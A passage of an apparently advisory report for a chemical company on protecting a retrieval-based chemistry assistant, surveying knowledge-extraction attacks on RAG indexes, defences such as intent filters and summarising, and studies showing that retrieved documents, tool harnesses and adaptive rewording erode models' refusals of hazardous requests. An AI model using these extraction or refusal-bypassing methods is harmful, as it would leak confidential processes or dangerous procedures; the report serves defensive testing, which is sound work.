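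Chemical software also uses molecular fingerprints, lists of numbers that record which small fragments a molecule contains. Companies have long exchanged fingerprints with outside partners because many chemists thought nobody could recover the structure from them. Neuraldecipher (Le, Winter and colleagues, 2020) was an early demonstration that structures could be recovered. It correctly reconstructed up to 69% of about 112,000 test molecules from long fingerprints that counted each fragment, and did worse with shorter ones. Later methods have improved on this. Ucak and colleagues (2023) restored structures from several types of fingerprint with high accuracy, and Meyer and colleagues (2025) showed how to list the molecules that match a given fingerprint.

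A fingerprint contains no reaction conditions, so leaking one doesn't expose a process. But for a drug company, the structure of an unpublished candidate may be more valuable than the process. Fennmoor should give embeddings and fingerprints the same access rules, encryption and deletion dates as the text or structures they came from.

### Keeping private passages away from the outside model

The most reliable protection is not to send the passages. Fennmoor could have a local model answer whenever the search returns a passage from a secret procedure, and send everything else to a stronger external model. Its index labels already contain the information needed to do this.

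The local model would probably have to answer most questions. A typical Fennmoor chemist can read 500 procedures, 90 of them secret. If the seven passages for a question came from those 500 at random, the chance that at least one was secret would be 1 − 0.82⁷, or about 75%. The local model would then answer about 750 of the 1,000 daily questions, and probably more, since chemists mostly ask about their own projects. Once a secret passage is in a conversation, the rest of it also has to stay local, because each new prompt usually includes the earlier answers.

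Fennmoor therefore needs a good local model. It would be simpler to use that model for every question about the archive and keep the outside model for general chemistry questions that need no company records. Those questions can still reveal what Fennmoor is working on, so the software should show the chemist exactly what it is about to send.

### Contract manufacturers and regulators

Some outsiders need the complete procedure. A contract manufacturer, for example, can't make another company's product from a masked summary. It keeps its own batch records, possibly for several competing customers, and may load them into its own assistant, where Fennmoor's permissions have no effect.

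The manufacturing contract should specify whether the manufacturer may index Fennmoor's records, where its model runs, and when it must delete the copies. A manufacturer that indexes the records should keep each customer's in a separate index. Fennmoor could also split a valuable process between two manufacturers so that neither has all of it, but this costs more and makes problems harder to trace.

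Companies have less control over what regulators do. A company applying to sell a drug in the United States must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how it makes the drug. In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant for its staff, and said its models "do not train on data submitted by regulated industry". Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said that "all information stays within the agency", according to the trade publication R&D World. R&D World also cites a Politico report that some drug and device makers asked the agency to keep their submissions out of Elsa.

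The promise that data stays within the agency may mean only that the FDA controls the data, even if it is on another company's machines. The FDA says that Elsa 4.0, a later version, runs in a Google cloud environment approved at "FedRAMP High", a demanding US government security level. An unnamed official told the regulatory news service RAPS (2025) that Elsa was built on Anthropic's Claude. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can read submissions, since a cloud provider can run a model without sending prompts to its developer.

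According to a privacy assessment by HHS, the FDA's parent department, Elsa has no direct access to the agency's internal databases, and users control which materials go into it. If so, a company's process description enters Elsa only if a reviewer adds it. But the FDA's list of new features in Elsa 4.0 includes custom agents and better search in "large document repositories". An applicant can't tell from these statements how many submissions one search could cover.

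Lawyers at Hogan Lovells have asked whether Elsa must "forget" one company's application before staff use it on another's. The FDA says Elsa doesn't train on what staff enter or what companies submit. But retrieval could still carry text from one application into work on the next, through a document library, a saved chat or a custom agent. The FDA may well have controls for this, and its staff have a legal duty to protect trade secrets whatever software they use. An applicant can clearly mark the confidential parts of its submission and ask how long Elsa's document libraries last and who can search them.

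### The Copenhagen dispute

A case from biology shows what can happen when someone suspects a supplier of reusing unpublished work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had found an unusual enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that AI agents at the company's biology lab found an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses.

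Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had spent four years studying the enzyme system that Claude reportedly discovered. The team had not yet published its findings, but it had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and shared important results with them, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden şüpheleniyor* (2026). Mestre asked whether the model had reached the result by its own reasoning or whether his team's work had partly steered it. He also worried that Anthropic might train future versions on the team's research, and said it was important to raise that possibility. He decided to stop using Claude, according to Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* (2026).

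Anthropic said it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, whose team had not yet published anything about the system.

Both versions could be true, since two groups looking for strange patterns in DNA could find the same one independently. The team's earlier work shows who found it first, but not how Anthropic found it. To show that Anthropic reused the team's results, Mestre would need evidence from training data or access logs that Anthropic holds. Anthropic is in a better position but would still find it hard to convince outsiders, because it would have to show that the results were not in anything its models had learned from or its staff had read. The type of user account also matters, since Anthropic's consumer terms allow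 training on chats with the user's permission and its business terms normally don't.

A chemical company in the same position could have stronger evidence of copying. No public database contains the unusual order of additions that Fennmoor's chemists arrived at after thirty failed batches, so finding the same order in a rival's process or a public model's output would suggest copying more strongly than two DNA searches with the same result. But a rival would probably use the process in its own plant, where Fennmoor would never see it.

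Fennmoor can prepare for such a dispute by keeping a dated record of everything it sends to each supplier and negotiating the right to have an independent auditor inspect the supplier's training and access records. A zero-retention agreement would help more, because a supplier that keeps to it has no transcripts for anyone to train on or read.

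## Measuring how much of the index can be extracted through the assistant

Contracts and local models limit what outside companies can collect, but Fennmoor's own users still see the archive through the assistant's answers, and anyone with an account can keep asking. Permissions limit what a user could extract in total. How fast they could extract it depends on the search, the model and how persistently they ask. A company can measure this by having its own staff attempt an extraction. Published tests use a similar method, with automated questions and public documents.

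### What a leakage test counts

The assistant can't reveal a passage that the search never found, so most tests start by counting what the search returns. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, use a measure called retrieval extraction effectiveness:

effectiveness = distinct target passages retrieved / all passages retrieved

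The target passages are the ones the attacker wants, which can be the entire index. Effectiveness is the number of different target passages retrieved divided by the total number of results, including repeats. If ten questions return five passages each, and the 50 results include 20 different target passages, the effectiveness is 40%. An attacker who asks the same question ten times gets the same five passages each time, so the effectiveness is at most 10%.

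Much of what the search finds never reaches the user, because the model may refuse to answer or use only one sentence. Qi and colleagues therefore also measure how closely each answer matches the passages behind it, in both wording and embedding similarity. Their attack success rate is a much looser measure, since it counts any informative answer for which the search found at least one target passage. An assistant that answered every honest question well would score nearly 100%.

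Other researchers report the share of all passages in the collection that an attacker recovered, as Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*. A test that finds 245 different passages among 1,000 results has an effectiveness of 24.5%, but it has recovered 1.2% of an index of 20,000 passages, or 49% of an index of 500. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 135 works and concluded that leakage figures from different studies can't be compared. They recommend reporting the share recovered together with the number of questions it took. Fennmoor would want both, because the number of questions also shows how long its staff would have to notice an attack.

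None of these counts measures whether a reworded answer still reveals confidential information. *KFS-RAG* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general-knowledge questions by having a language model paraphrase the whole collection before the attack. Word overlap with the source fell from 0.727 to 0.171, but similarity of meaning fell only from 0.901 to 0.707, and the attack still recovered 39.9% of passages, down from 70.8%. Paraphrasing also lowered one answer-quality score from 0.593 to 0.498 on questions that needed facts from several documents.

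Word overlap is an especially poor measure of leakage in chemistry. Suppose a dye record reads "Keep the tank at 60 °C for three hours before cooling." The answer "Hold it at sixty degrees, and start to cool after 180 minutes" shares almost no words with the record but reveals the full instruction. The answer "Keep the tank at 80 °C for three hours before cooling" shares ten of the record's eleven words but gives the wrong temperature. Xie and colleagues count a passage as recovered only if the answer is close to it in both wording and meaning, so their rule would probably count the harmless second answer as a leak and miss the damaging first one.

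Testers can't tell a leak from proper use by measuring how similar an answer is to an indexed passage, since a good answer draws on the same passage. They therefore have to decide what an account shouldn't be able to get before they can interpret a similarity score.

### The KDD 2026 benchmark

Qi and colleagues published their benchmark at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. It compares six extraction methods and four defences under the same conditions, which earlier studies had not done. In their survey, Xu and colleagues found that it was the only one of 15 evaluation studies centred on what an attacker can accumulate over many questions. Only 2 of the survey's 56 defence papers deal with harm that builds up across questions, compared with 31 of its 64 attack papers.

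The benchmark's four collections are about 112,000 medical exchanges between patients and doctors, 517,000 emails from the energy company Enron, 26,000 Harry Potter items and 1,300 Pokémon entries. None is about chemistry. Five of the six extraction methods openly tell the model to reproduce the retrieved text, while the sixth asks only questions that an ordinary user might ask.

With no defence in place, average retrieval effectiveness ranged from 11.7% for the weakest method to 60.9% for the strongest. The ordinary-looking questions scored 24.5%, which is the more relevant figure for Fennmoor. The 60.9% method works well only if the attacker knows which embedding model the index uses, whereas the ordinary questions did about as well with or without that knowledge. An employee about to leave for a competitor is also more likely to ask normal questions than to run attack software. However,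 a refinement the team tried raised the scores of all six methods, bringing the ordinary-looking questions to 35.5%.

### What the four defences achieved

The intent filter is a separate language model that checks each question and blocks it if it looks like an attempt at extraction. It blocked most questions from the five methods that openly ask for copying, but almost none of the ordinary-looking ones. Its only input is the text of the question, and "Which impurities turned up in the 2009 batches?" is the same text whether it comes from a chemist fixing a process or from one collecting material for a new employer. The filter is still worth having against crude attempts, but Fennmoor shouldn't expect it to catch an insider.

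The similarity threshold makes the search discard any passage whose embedding is too far from the question's. In the main comparison, it cut the strongest method's effectiveness score from 60.9% to 24.0% but raised the score for ordinary-looking questions from 24.5% to 31.3%. The increase probably reflects a smaller denominator, since the threshold removes weak matches, rather than any help to the attacker. If it removed 400 of 1,000 results, for example, 31.3% of the remaining 600 would be 188 distinct passages, down from 245. A defence can therefore raise the effectiveness score while reducing the loss, which is another reason to report the number of passages as well.

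Stricter thresholds of 0.5 or 0.7 cut retrieval effectiveness close to zero for nearly every attack method, but they also made the search worse for honest users. Recall, the share of relevant passages that the search finds for these users, dropped sharply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. At a chemical company, this would often affect new staff, who ask about a dye in vague terms because they don't know its in-house name. A thief from the project team would know the exact vocabulary, so the threshold wouldn't stop them.

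A confidentiality instruction tells the model not to reveal raw or private text from the retrieved documents. It reduced copying and the success rate for most extraction methods. The exception was again the ordinary-looking questions, which the model seldom refused. The instruction also relies on the model to enforce it, which is a weakness of any such rule.

Summarising was the most consistent defence at the answer stage. The model summarises the retrieved text in just enough detail to answer the question, and returns an empty summary if the text is unrelated to the question. In an extra test on Vietnamese medical records, this cut one method's wording score from 100 to 4.17. The ordinary-looking questions scored only 1.98 there before any defence, despite a retrieval effectiveness of 24.17%, because they got the model to discuss the records without quoting them, which barely raises a wording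 score.

Xie and colleagues report less encouraging results for summarising. They ran two persistent attacks, with up to 1,500 attempts each, on three collections of 500 passages. Without a defence, the attacks recovered between 49.6% and 97.4% of the passages. Summarising cut the average recovery to 0.67 times the undefended level, and reranking the results barely changed it. A chemistry assistant may expose even more if its citations show the exact source text, as those in Bayer's PRINCE do.

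In a smaller comparison on the Harry Potter and Pokémon collections, Qi and colleagues found that rewriting the whole collection in advance did better than summarising. They estimated that rewriting the Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. Fennmoor could afford that, but rewriting has the same drawback as masking, because the numbers a chemist needs are often the confidential ones.

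The format of the documents also affected how much private information leaked. The team compared whole records, fixed-length pieces with a 20% overlap, and triplets, which are short statements linking two things, such as a compound and its yield. Fixed-length pieces leaked the least private information per token retrieved, because they cut records at arbitrary points and repeat text. Triplets leaked the most because they contain little else. A company that converts old scale-up reports into tables of conditions and yields would probably see the same effect, with each search result becoming more useful both to its chemists and to anyone trying to steal the procedures. This is a reason to give the tables permissions at least as strict as those on the reports, but not a good reason to leave the reports unconverted, since a patient user can ask for the neighbouring pieces.

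Xie and colleagues go further than these defences. In a footnote, they advise against putting highly confidential assets into any RAG system, and their first example is proprietary chemical processes. This advice is right for an assistant that customers or the public can use, but following it inside a company would exclude the records that justify building the assistant. Fennmoor leaves 30 procedures out of its index and accepts the risk for 2,970, which is defensible only if the permissions work and somebody tests them.

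### Which protections are mature

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of privacy in RAG systems, reviewed 72 papers from a search that ended in July 2025. It gave each protection two scores between 0 and 1. Relevance reflects how much attention researchers have paid to the protection. Maturity is the average of three shares: papers that published their code, papers that tested on more than one dataset, and papers that discussed the overhead of running the protection. The scores are relative, so a zero marks the lowest in the set and doesn't mean that no work exists.

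| Protection | Relevance | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Access control on the index | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Running the model locally | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Differential privacy (adding calibrated noise) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Changing how many passages the search returns, or their order | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Similarity thresholds | 0.19 | 0.22 |

By this standard, nothing in the table is mature. About a quarter of the 72 papers discussed practical matters such as speed and cost, and very few tested anything on a live system. Bodea and colleagues also found no experiments on protections used one after another, which is how a sensible company would use them. The papers therefore don't show whether a threshold followed by summarising protects twice as well as either alone or hardly better.

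The low score for access control reflects how little RAG researchers have tested permissions, so a company would be misled if it took the score as a verdict on how well they work. Researchers have little reason to publish on a database lookup that ordinary business software has used for decades. Differential privacy scores higher but suits a synthesis archive badly. It limits how much any one record can affect an answer, but a chemist who asks about the 2009 report wants an answer that depends entirely on that record. Fennmoor should rely on permissions first and treat the other protections as ways to slow down someone who already has access.

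### What 24.5% would mean at Fennmoor

Suppose someone asks Fennmoor's assistant 200 questions and the search returns five passages for each, or 1,000 in total. At 24.5% effectiveness, 245 of them are distinct. If each passage were a complete procedure, the person would have retrieved about 1.2% of the 20,000 procedures. With seven passages per question, as in PRINCE, they would have retrieved 343 distinct passages, or 1.7%. The average Fennmoor user asks three or four questions a day, so 200 questions amount to about 60 working days of normal use, but someone could ask them all in a single day.

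Permissions change what those 245 passages are likely to contain. The table assumes that the search picks evenly from whatever the account can reach.

| Set-up | Procedures within reach | Share taken | Secret procedures among the 245 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission checks | 20,000 | 1.2% | About 37 |
| Project permissions | 17,090 | 1.4% | About 1 |
| Project permissions and the limit of 500 | 500 | 49% | About 44 |

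However many questions they ask, a user limited to 500 procedures can reach only those and the ten a month they may swap in. The limit removes mostly harmless records, so the project's 90 secrets make up a larger share of what remains. Someone asking at random would therefore collect more secrets with the limit than without it, which explains the last row. In practice, a thief would ask about their own project rather than at random, and could get most of the 90 under either set-up. A test that reported only the share of the whole archive extracted would not show this.

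Real procedures are also longer than one passage. If each is about twenty passages long, 245 passages could be one passage from each of 245 procedures or the complete text of twelve. A competitor would much prefer the twelve complete procedures, but the effectiveness score is the same in both cases.

### Why the benchmark figure may not transfer

Synthesis procedures share far more routine text than emails or medical questions do, so searches might keep returning near-copies and find fewer useful passages. But a Fennmoor chemist knows the project names, the products and the people, and could probably choose better questions than an automated method that starts with only the general subject. These differences would move the figure in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger without a test. Results varied even within medicine, where the ordinary-looking questions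 scored 15.83% on Chinese records and 24.17% on Vietnamese ones.

The benchmark tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and small open models from Llama and Qwen, all old by late 2026. The commercial models copied more text when told to, which the team attributes to better instruction-following. Newer models follow instructions even better, but that includes instructions to keep information confidential.

The closest evidence from chemistry comes from *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024), which tested models that predict the properties of molecules. It found that outsiders could sometimes tell whether a particular structure had been in the training data. This could expose an unpublished drug candidate, but not the process for making it. The finding also concerns a model's training data, not documents that a search retrieves.

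Even a perfect chemical benchmark would leave a more basic problem, which is that an average treats all procedures as equal when one may be worth more than the other 19,999. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd defence that fully exposes one record and protects all the others. It passes the standard tests, and does so more easily as the dataset grows. At Fennmoor, an assistant that gave away only the company's most valuable process would have leaked 0.005% of the archive. Adding 20,000 safety data sheets to the index would halve that figure without protecting anything.

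Aerni and colleagues also re-examined five real defences for image classifiers. They adapted the attack to each defence and measured leakage for the most exposed records instead of the average record. The original evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. That figure doesn't carry over to chemistry assistants, which are very different from image classifiers, but the argument against relying on averages applies to any collection in which some records matter more than others.

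Xie and colleagues explicitly limit their work to large-scale copying, noting that extracting single facts with narrow questions is a very inefficient way to rebuild a collection. They are right, but this inefficiency doesn't protect a company whose rival wants only one process.

### A test with planted procedures

Fennmoor can get a more useful answer by testing its own assistant with invented records. For trained models, Aerni and colleagues similarly recommend inserting artificial records that resemble the most vulnerable real ones and measuring leakage only on the artificial records.

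A process chemist writes 40 fictitious procedures for harmless products such as dye intermediates. Each contains one protected step, such as an unusual order of additions, that appears nowhere else and that a good chemist would not guess. Hazardous requests need a separate test, so none of the procedures should describe anything dangerous. The procedures go into a copy of the index with the same labels, permissions and model as the live one. They should stay out of the live index because a chemist might find an invented procedure there and try to follow it.

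| Where the ten procedures go | What a recovered step would show |
|---|---|
| The tester's own project | How much a stolen account or a departing employee could take |
| Other projects | A failure of the permission checks |
| Other projects, with parts pasted into reports that the tester may read | Labels that didn't follow the copied text |
| Nowhere complete, with the step spread over three ordinary records | A secret that someone could piece together |

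The testers get normal accounts, the name of each product and a fixed number of questions, say 200 per product. Some should be chemists from other departments, who know how colleagues write but haven't seen the planted records. The testers can also use published automated methods, though these would mainly show how well the assistant withstands crude attacks. Software should log every passage the search returns, so Fennmoor can see whether a secret wasn't revealed because the search never found it or because the model left it out of the answer.

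The log can also help testers choose new questions. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) describes choosing each new test question to reach passages that earlier questions missed. Without a method like this, testers tend to keep retrieving the same popular records, and a clean result is weak evidence about the rest of the index. Fennmoor could use such questions to check the permissions across all 33 project indexes and leave the planted records to the chemists.

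To score the leak, a chemist who has never seen the planted records tries to write out the protected step using only the assistant's answers. A colleague then compares the attempt with the original and decides whether it would work, would at least save a competitor serious effort, or is worthless. This deals with the paraphrase problem, since a temperature counts as a leak only if it is correct, however the assistant words it.

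For comparison, another chemist should attempt the same steps with the public literature and a current public model, but without the assistant. If they succeed as often, the invented steps were too easy to guess and the test has to start again with harder ones. Doing the same exercise on a few real secrets would be uncomfortable but worthwhile, because it would show whether those secrets are still hard to work out. Whoever runs it should use a local model.

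Fennmoor should report the results one procedure at a time, starting with the worst loss and the number of questions it took. An average over all 40 would mix a serious permission failure with losses that the company already expects from someone's own project. If testers recover none of the ten steps in other projects, the true recovery rate for similar procedures could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Even one recovered step would show a flaw in the permissions that Fennmoor should fix before launch.

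One chemist would need about a month to write the 40 procedures, at half a day each. The company can reuse them whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the search settings, as long as it finds testers who haven't seen them.

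## Testing whether retrieval makes the assistant answer hazardous requests

Fennmoor's extraction test uses only harmless planted procedures, so it can't show what the assistant does when someone asks for a dangerous one. The assistant's model may refuse such requests reliably when used alone, but several studies have found that models answer more of them once connected to documents or tools. Fennmoor has 120 hazardous procedures in its index, and it still relies partly on the model to refuse requests for the ones a user can reach.

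### Why a refusal can disappear

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly by using questions with no documents attached. Retrieval adds pages of text for the model to answer from. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, suspect that models treat this as a summarising task, to which their refusal training applies less strongly. A model that answers may also add information from its training, even if its instructions tell it to use only the documents.

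Tools can have the same effect. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same harmful requests in two setups. It refused 58% of them as a plain chatbot and 3% when the prompt also gave it a role, instructions for using tools and a description of each tool. The team then added these parts one at a time and measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning chance. The plain chatbot scored 0.927, and adding the tool descriptions brought the score down to 0.740. Padding the chatbot's prompt to the same length left it at 0.916, so length wasn't the main cause of the drop.

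The cause seems to be the format of the tool descriptions, which software normally gives to a model in a rigid, computer-readable layout. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions as plain text, the score recovered to 0.885, but when they kept the layout and replaced the words with nonsense, it reached only 0.776. They suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat this layout as a cue to act. They also had four models judge each request before using any tools. The models refused 70.6% of harmful requests on average with plain-text descriptions and 45.0% with the usual layout. But GPT-5.4-mini refused more with the usual layout, so the explanation may not hold for every newer model.

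The subject of the retrieved documents also affects whether a model complies. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, scored the answers of eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without retrieval, 2.66 with a relevant web page and 1.72 with an irrelevant one. Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. Those pages often lacked the harmful details, which suggests that the topic led the models to draw on their own knowledge. A chemical company's index is full of safety data sheets and incident reports, which could have the same effect. Warning pages had much less effect on most of the commercial models tested, adding under 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

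### Refusals with and without documents

An and colleagues ran the first large comparison. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first alone and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. Eight models gave far more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed very low with and without retrieval.

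Most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe documents, which is the study's best-known finding. It needs some arithmetic to interpret. In 94.7% of searches, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and the model then gave an unsafe response 7.9% of the time. In the other 5.3%, at least one paragraph did, and the rate was 31.5%. Together these give the overall figure:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

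The safe searches contribute about 7.5 of the 9.2 percentage points, or 82% of the unsafe answers, because there are so many of them. But a search that found a harmful answer was four times as likely as a safe search to end in an unsafe response. Such searches are rare on Wikipedia but would be common in an archive that holds the requested procedure.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, also found that refusals generally fell when models could search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia. Adding an instruction to consider ethics, law and safety helped in most cases. It raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 86% back to 97%, but GPT-4o-mini's rate with Wikipedia fell further, to 76%. Fennmoor can easily include such an instruction but shouldn't rely on it.

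None of these studies controlled whether the documents contained the answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench*, released in September 2026, does. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) used a language model to help write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles answer, and tested five open models on 346 of them. They asked each model every question under four conditions: without documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't include the answer, and with random harmless documents. They supplied the documents directly, so a poor search engine couldn't make a model look safe. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

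| Model | Alone | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

All five models gave far more correct answers when the documents contained them. With random documents they gave almost none, but this doesn't mean the models had become more careful. In many of their refusals, they said that the documents lacked the information, and a model that refuses for this reason may well answer once the search improves.

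*RAG-Safety-Bench* found, as earlier work had, that a model's refusals without documents poorly predict its behavior with them. Of the five models, Qwen was the third safest without documents and the least safe when the answer was available. The studies disagree about documents that are on topic but harmless. An and colleagues found that these made most models less safe, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in harmful answers only for Qwen and a slight one for Phi. The different models and questions may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that An and colleagues counted a document as harmful only if two automated judges both flagged it, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained part of an answer, whereas *RAG-Safety-Bench* deliberately left out the article with the answer.

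For a company with an index of real procedures, the most relevant column is the one where the documents contain the answer. If someone asked once for each of Fennmoor's 120 hazardous procedures, and the assistant behaved like Llama-3.1-8B in the benchmark, it would give about 8 correct answers without retrieval and about 50 with the right passages. The benchmark tested small models without a company's safety instructions, so these figures are not a forecast for a 2026 assistant. However, answers drawn from tested procedures could be more useful than those drawn from the benchmark's encyclopedia articles.

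### Five science harnesses and 50 chemistry requests

The closest test to a chemistry assistant is *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, published by Lee, Sriram and Erichson in October 2026. They tested four GPT models, each on its own and in five agent harnesses built for chemistry or biomedical research, using 50 requests for ways to make a compound more harmful. They tried each direct request three times and counted a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer. They also used an adaptive attack, in which software repeatedly rewords a request based on the model's earlier replies. The table gives attack success rates, with the lowest and highest across the five harnesses.

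| Model | Direct, alone | Direct, in a harness | Adaptive, alone | Adaptive, in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

The 72% comes from GPT-5.2 in a harness called DrugAgent, and it probably overstates the danger. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, and no chemist checked whether they were right. DrugAgent also cut GPT-5.2's score on 50 difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, so some of the "successful" answers may have been chemically wrong. But the rate of explicit refusals did fall, from 98.7% to 18.7%. Another harness, STELLA, raised the science score to 76% and left the success rate for direct requests at 2%, so a company doesn't have to give up refusals to get a useful assistant.

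GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four, barely changed on direct requests. With 50 requests, the difference between 2% and 4% is one request. Adaptive rewording raised the success rate from 2% to between 8% and 30%, so a company that tested only direct requests would wrongly conclude that this model was safe in any of the five harnesses. Because of the cost, the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination, so the exact figures are uncertain.

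Even the result for direct requests is less reassuring than it looks. On its own, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46% of them, and in DrugAgent it refused 8.7%. Most of the remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful enough to count, perhaps because they were incomplete or wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve. A synthesis archive could remove it immediately by supplying the correct details.

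The team also switched off parts of two harnesses to find the cause. Without external tools, the adaptive attack's success rate against STELLA with GPT-5.5 went from 54% to 52%, and its success rate against Biomni went from 56% to 60%. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that tool descriptions are the main cause. But STELLA kept one tool, for running code, and the two studies used different models and attacks. Nobody can yet tell a company which component to remove, so it has to test the whole assistant.

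Web-searching assistants show a similar pattern across a wider range of subjects. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, tested 31 systems on hazardous questions from 12 fields, including chemistry. OpenAI's o3 rejected 82.2% of the questions when used alone and 45.0% when used in a research agent that searches the web. Neither this study nor the harness comparison connected a model to a company's own procedures, the condition that reduced safety most in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

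### Retrieval and ordinary safety advice

Fennmoor's chemists will ask about safe handling far more often than anyone asks for a weapon, and a wrong answer could injure them. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2026) found that giving a model official safety guidance usually didn't help.

The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios in which a model must spot hazards or predict the consequences of a mistake. The retrieval test added the two best passages before each question, drawn from an index of sources such as the US workplace-safety agency and the World Health Organization. Most models became less accurate, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and none improved consistently. The chemistry agent ChemCrow did slightly worse than its base models on multiple-choice questions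 and slightly better on scenarios.

Zhou and colleagues suggest "contextual distraction" as the reason, meaning that correct but general passages draw the model's attention away from the details of the situation. They didn't test this hypothesis separately. Two passages of at most 500 tokens may also have been too little text, or the wrong text, for questions that combine several hazards.

*Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that the tested models were already dated when the paper appeared. It recommends having the model answer first, then retrieving guidance and having it reconcile the two. Fennmoor could try this for general safety questions. It still needs retrieval for questions about its own processes, because only the company's records show, for example, that a particular batch once overheated.

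### A paired test for Fennmoor

Fennmoor can measure the effect of retrieval by sending the same requests through its assistant with and without the documents. A chemist from the hazard team writes one request for each of the 120 hazardous procedures in the index. Each request goes through each of four set-ups three times, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

| Set-up | What it measures |
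|---|---|
| Model alone | How often the model answers without any help |
| Model with the assistant's instructions and tools, but no passages | The effect of the harness |
| Complete assistant, with the 120 procedures and any copies removed from a test index | Whether related records draw out the model's own knowledge |
| Complete assistant, with the procedures in place | What a user could actually obtain |

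The test account needs permission to read all 120 procedures. Otherwise the search would return nothing for most requests, and the assistant would look safe for the same reason as the models with random documents. Any separate filters on questions and answers should be off at first so they don't hide a change in the model, then on for a final run of the complete assistant.

To compare two set-ups, Fennmoor should count the requests whose outcome changed. If b requests led to a hazardous release only with retrieval, c did so only without it, and n is the number of requests, then:

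change = (b − c) / n

Suppose b is 11, c is 1 and n is 120. The change is 8.3 percentage points, and if retrieval made no difference, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A split of 3 to 1 would be almost no evidence that retrieval makes a difference, but Fennmoor should still look closely at all three new releases. If none of the 120 requests led to a release, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5% at 95% confidence, and higher for requests worded with more skill.

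### Harmless questions as controls

An assistant that refuses everything would pass this test, and one that is bad at using documents can also look safe. An and colleagues found this in Gemma-7B, which seemed unaffected by retrieval. On harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, it was right only 42.5% of the time and refused 22.2% of the time, while the other ten models were right at least 63% of the time and refused under 5%.

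Fennmoor should therefore pair each hazardous request with a legitimate question about the same substance, such as how to store it, detect it or treat someone exposed to it. Li and colleagues wrote 600 such questions for *SciHazard*, which share the vocabulary of the hazardous ones but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. One research agent in their study had among the lowest harm scores but refused 88.3% of these harmless questions. Fennmoor's chemists should also check that the answers are correct, since the *LabSafety Bench* results suggest that retrieval can make safety advice worse without causing refusals.

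### Grading by chemists

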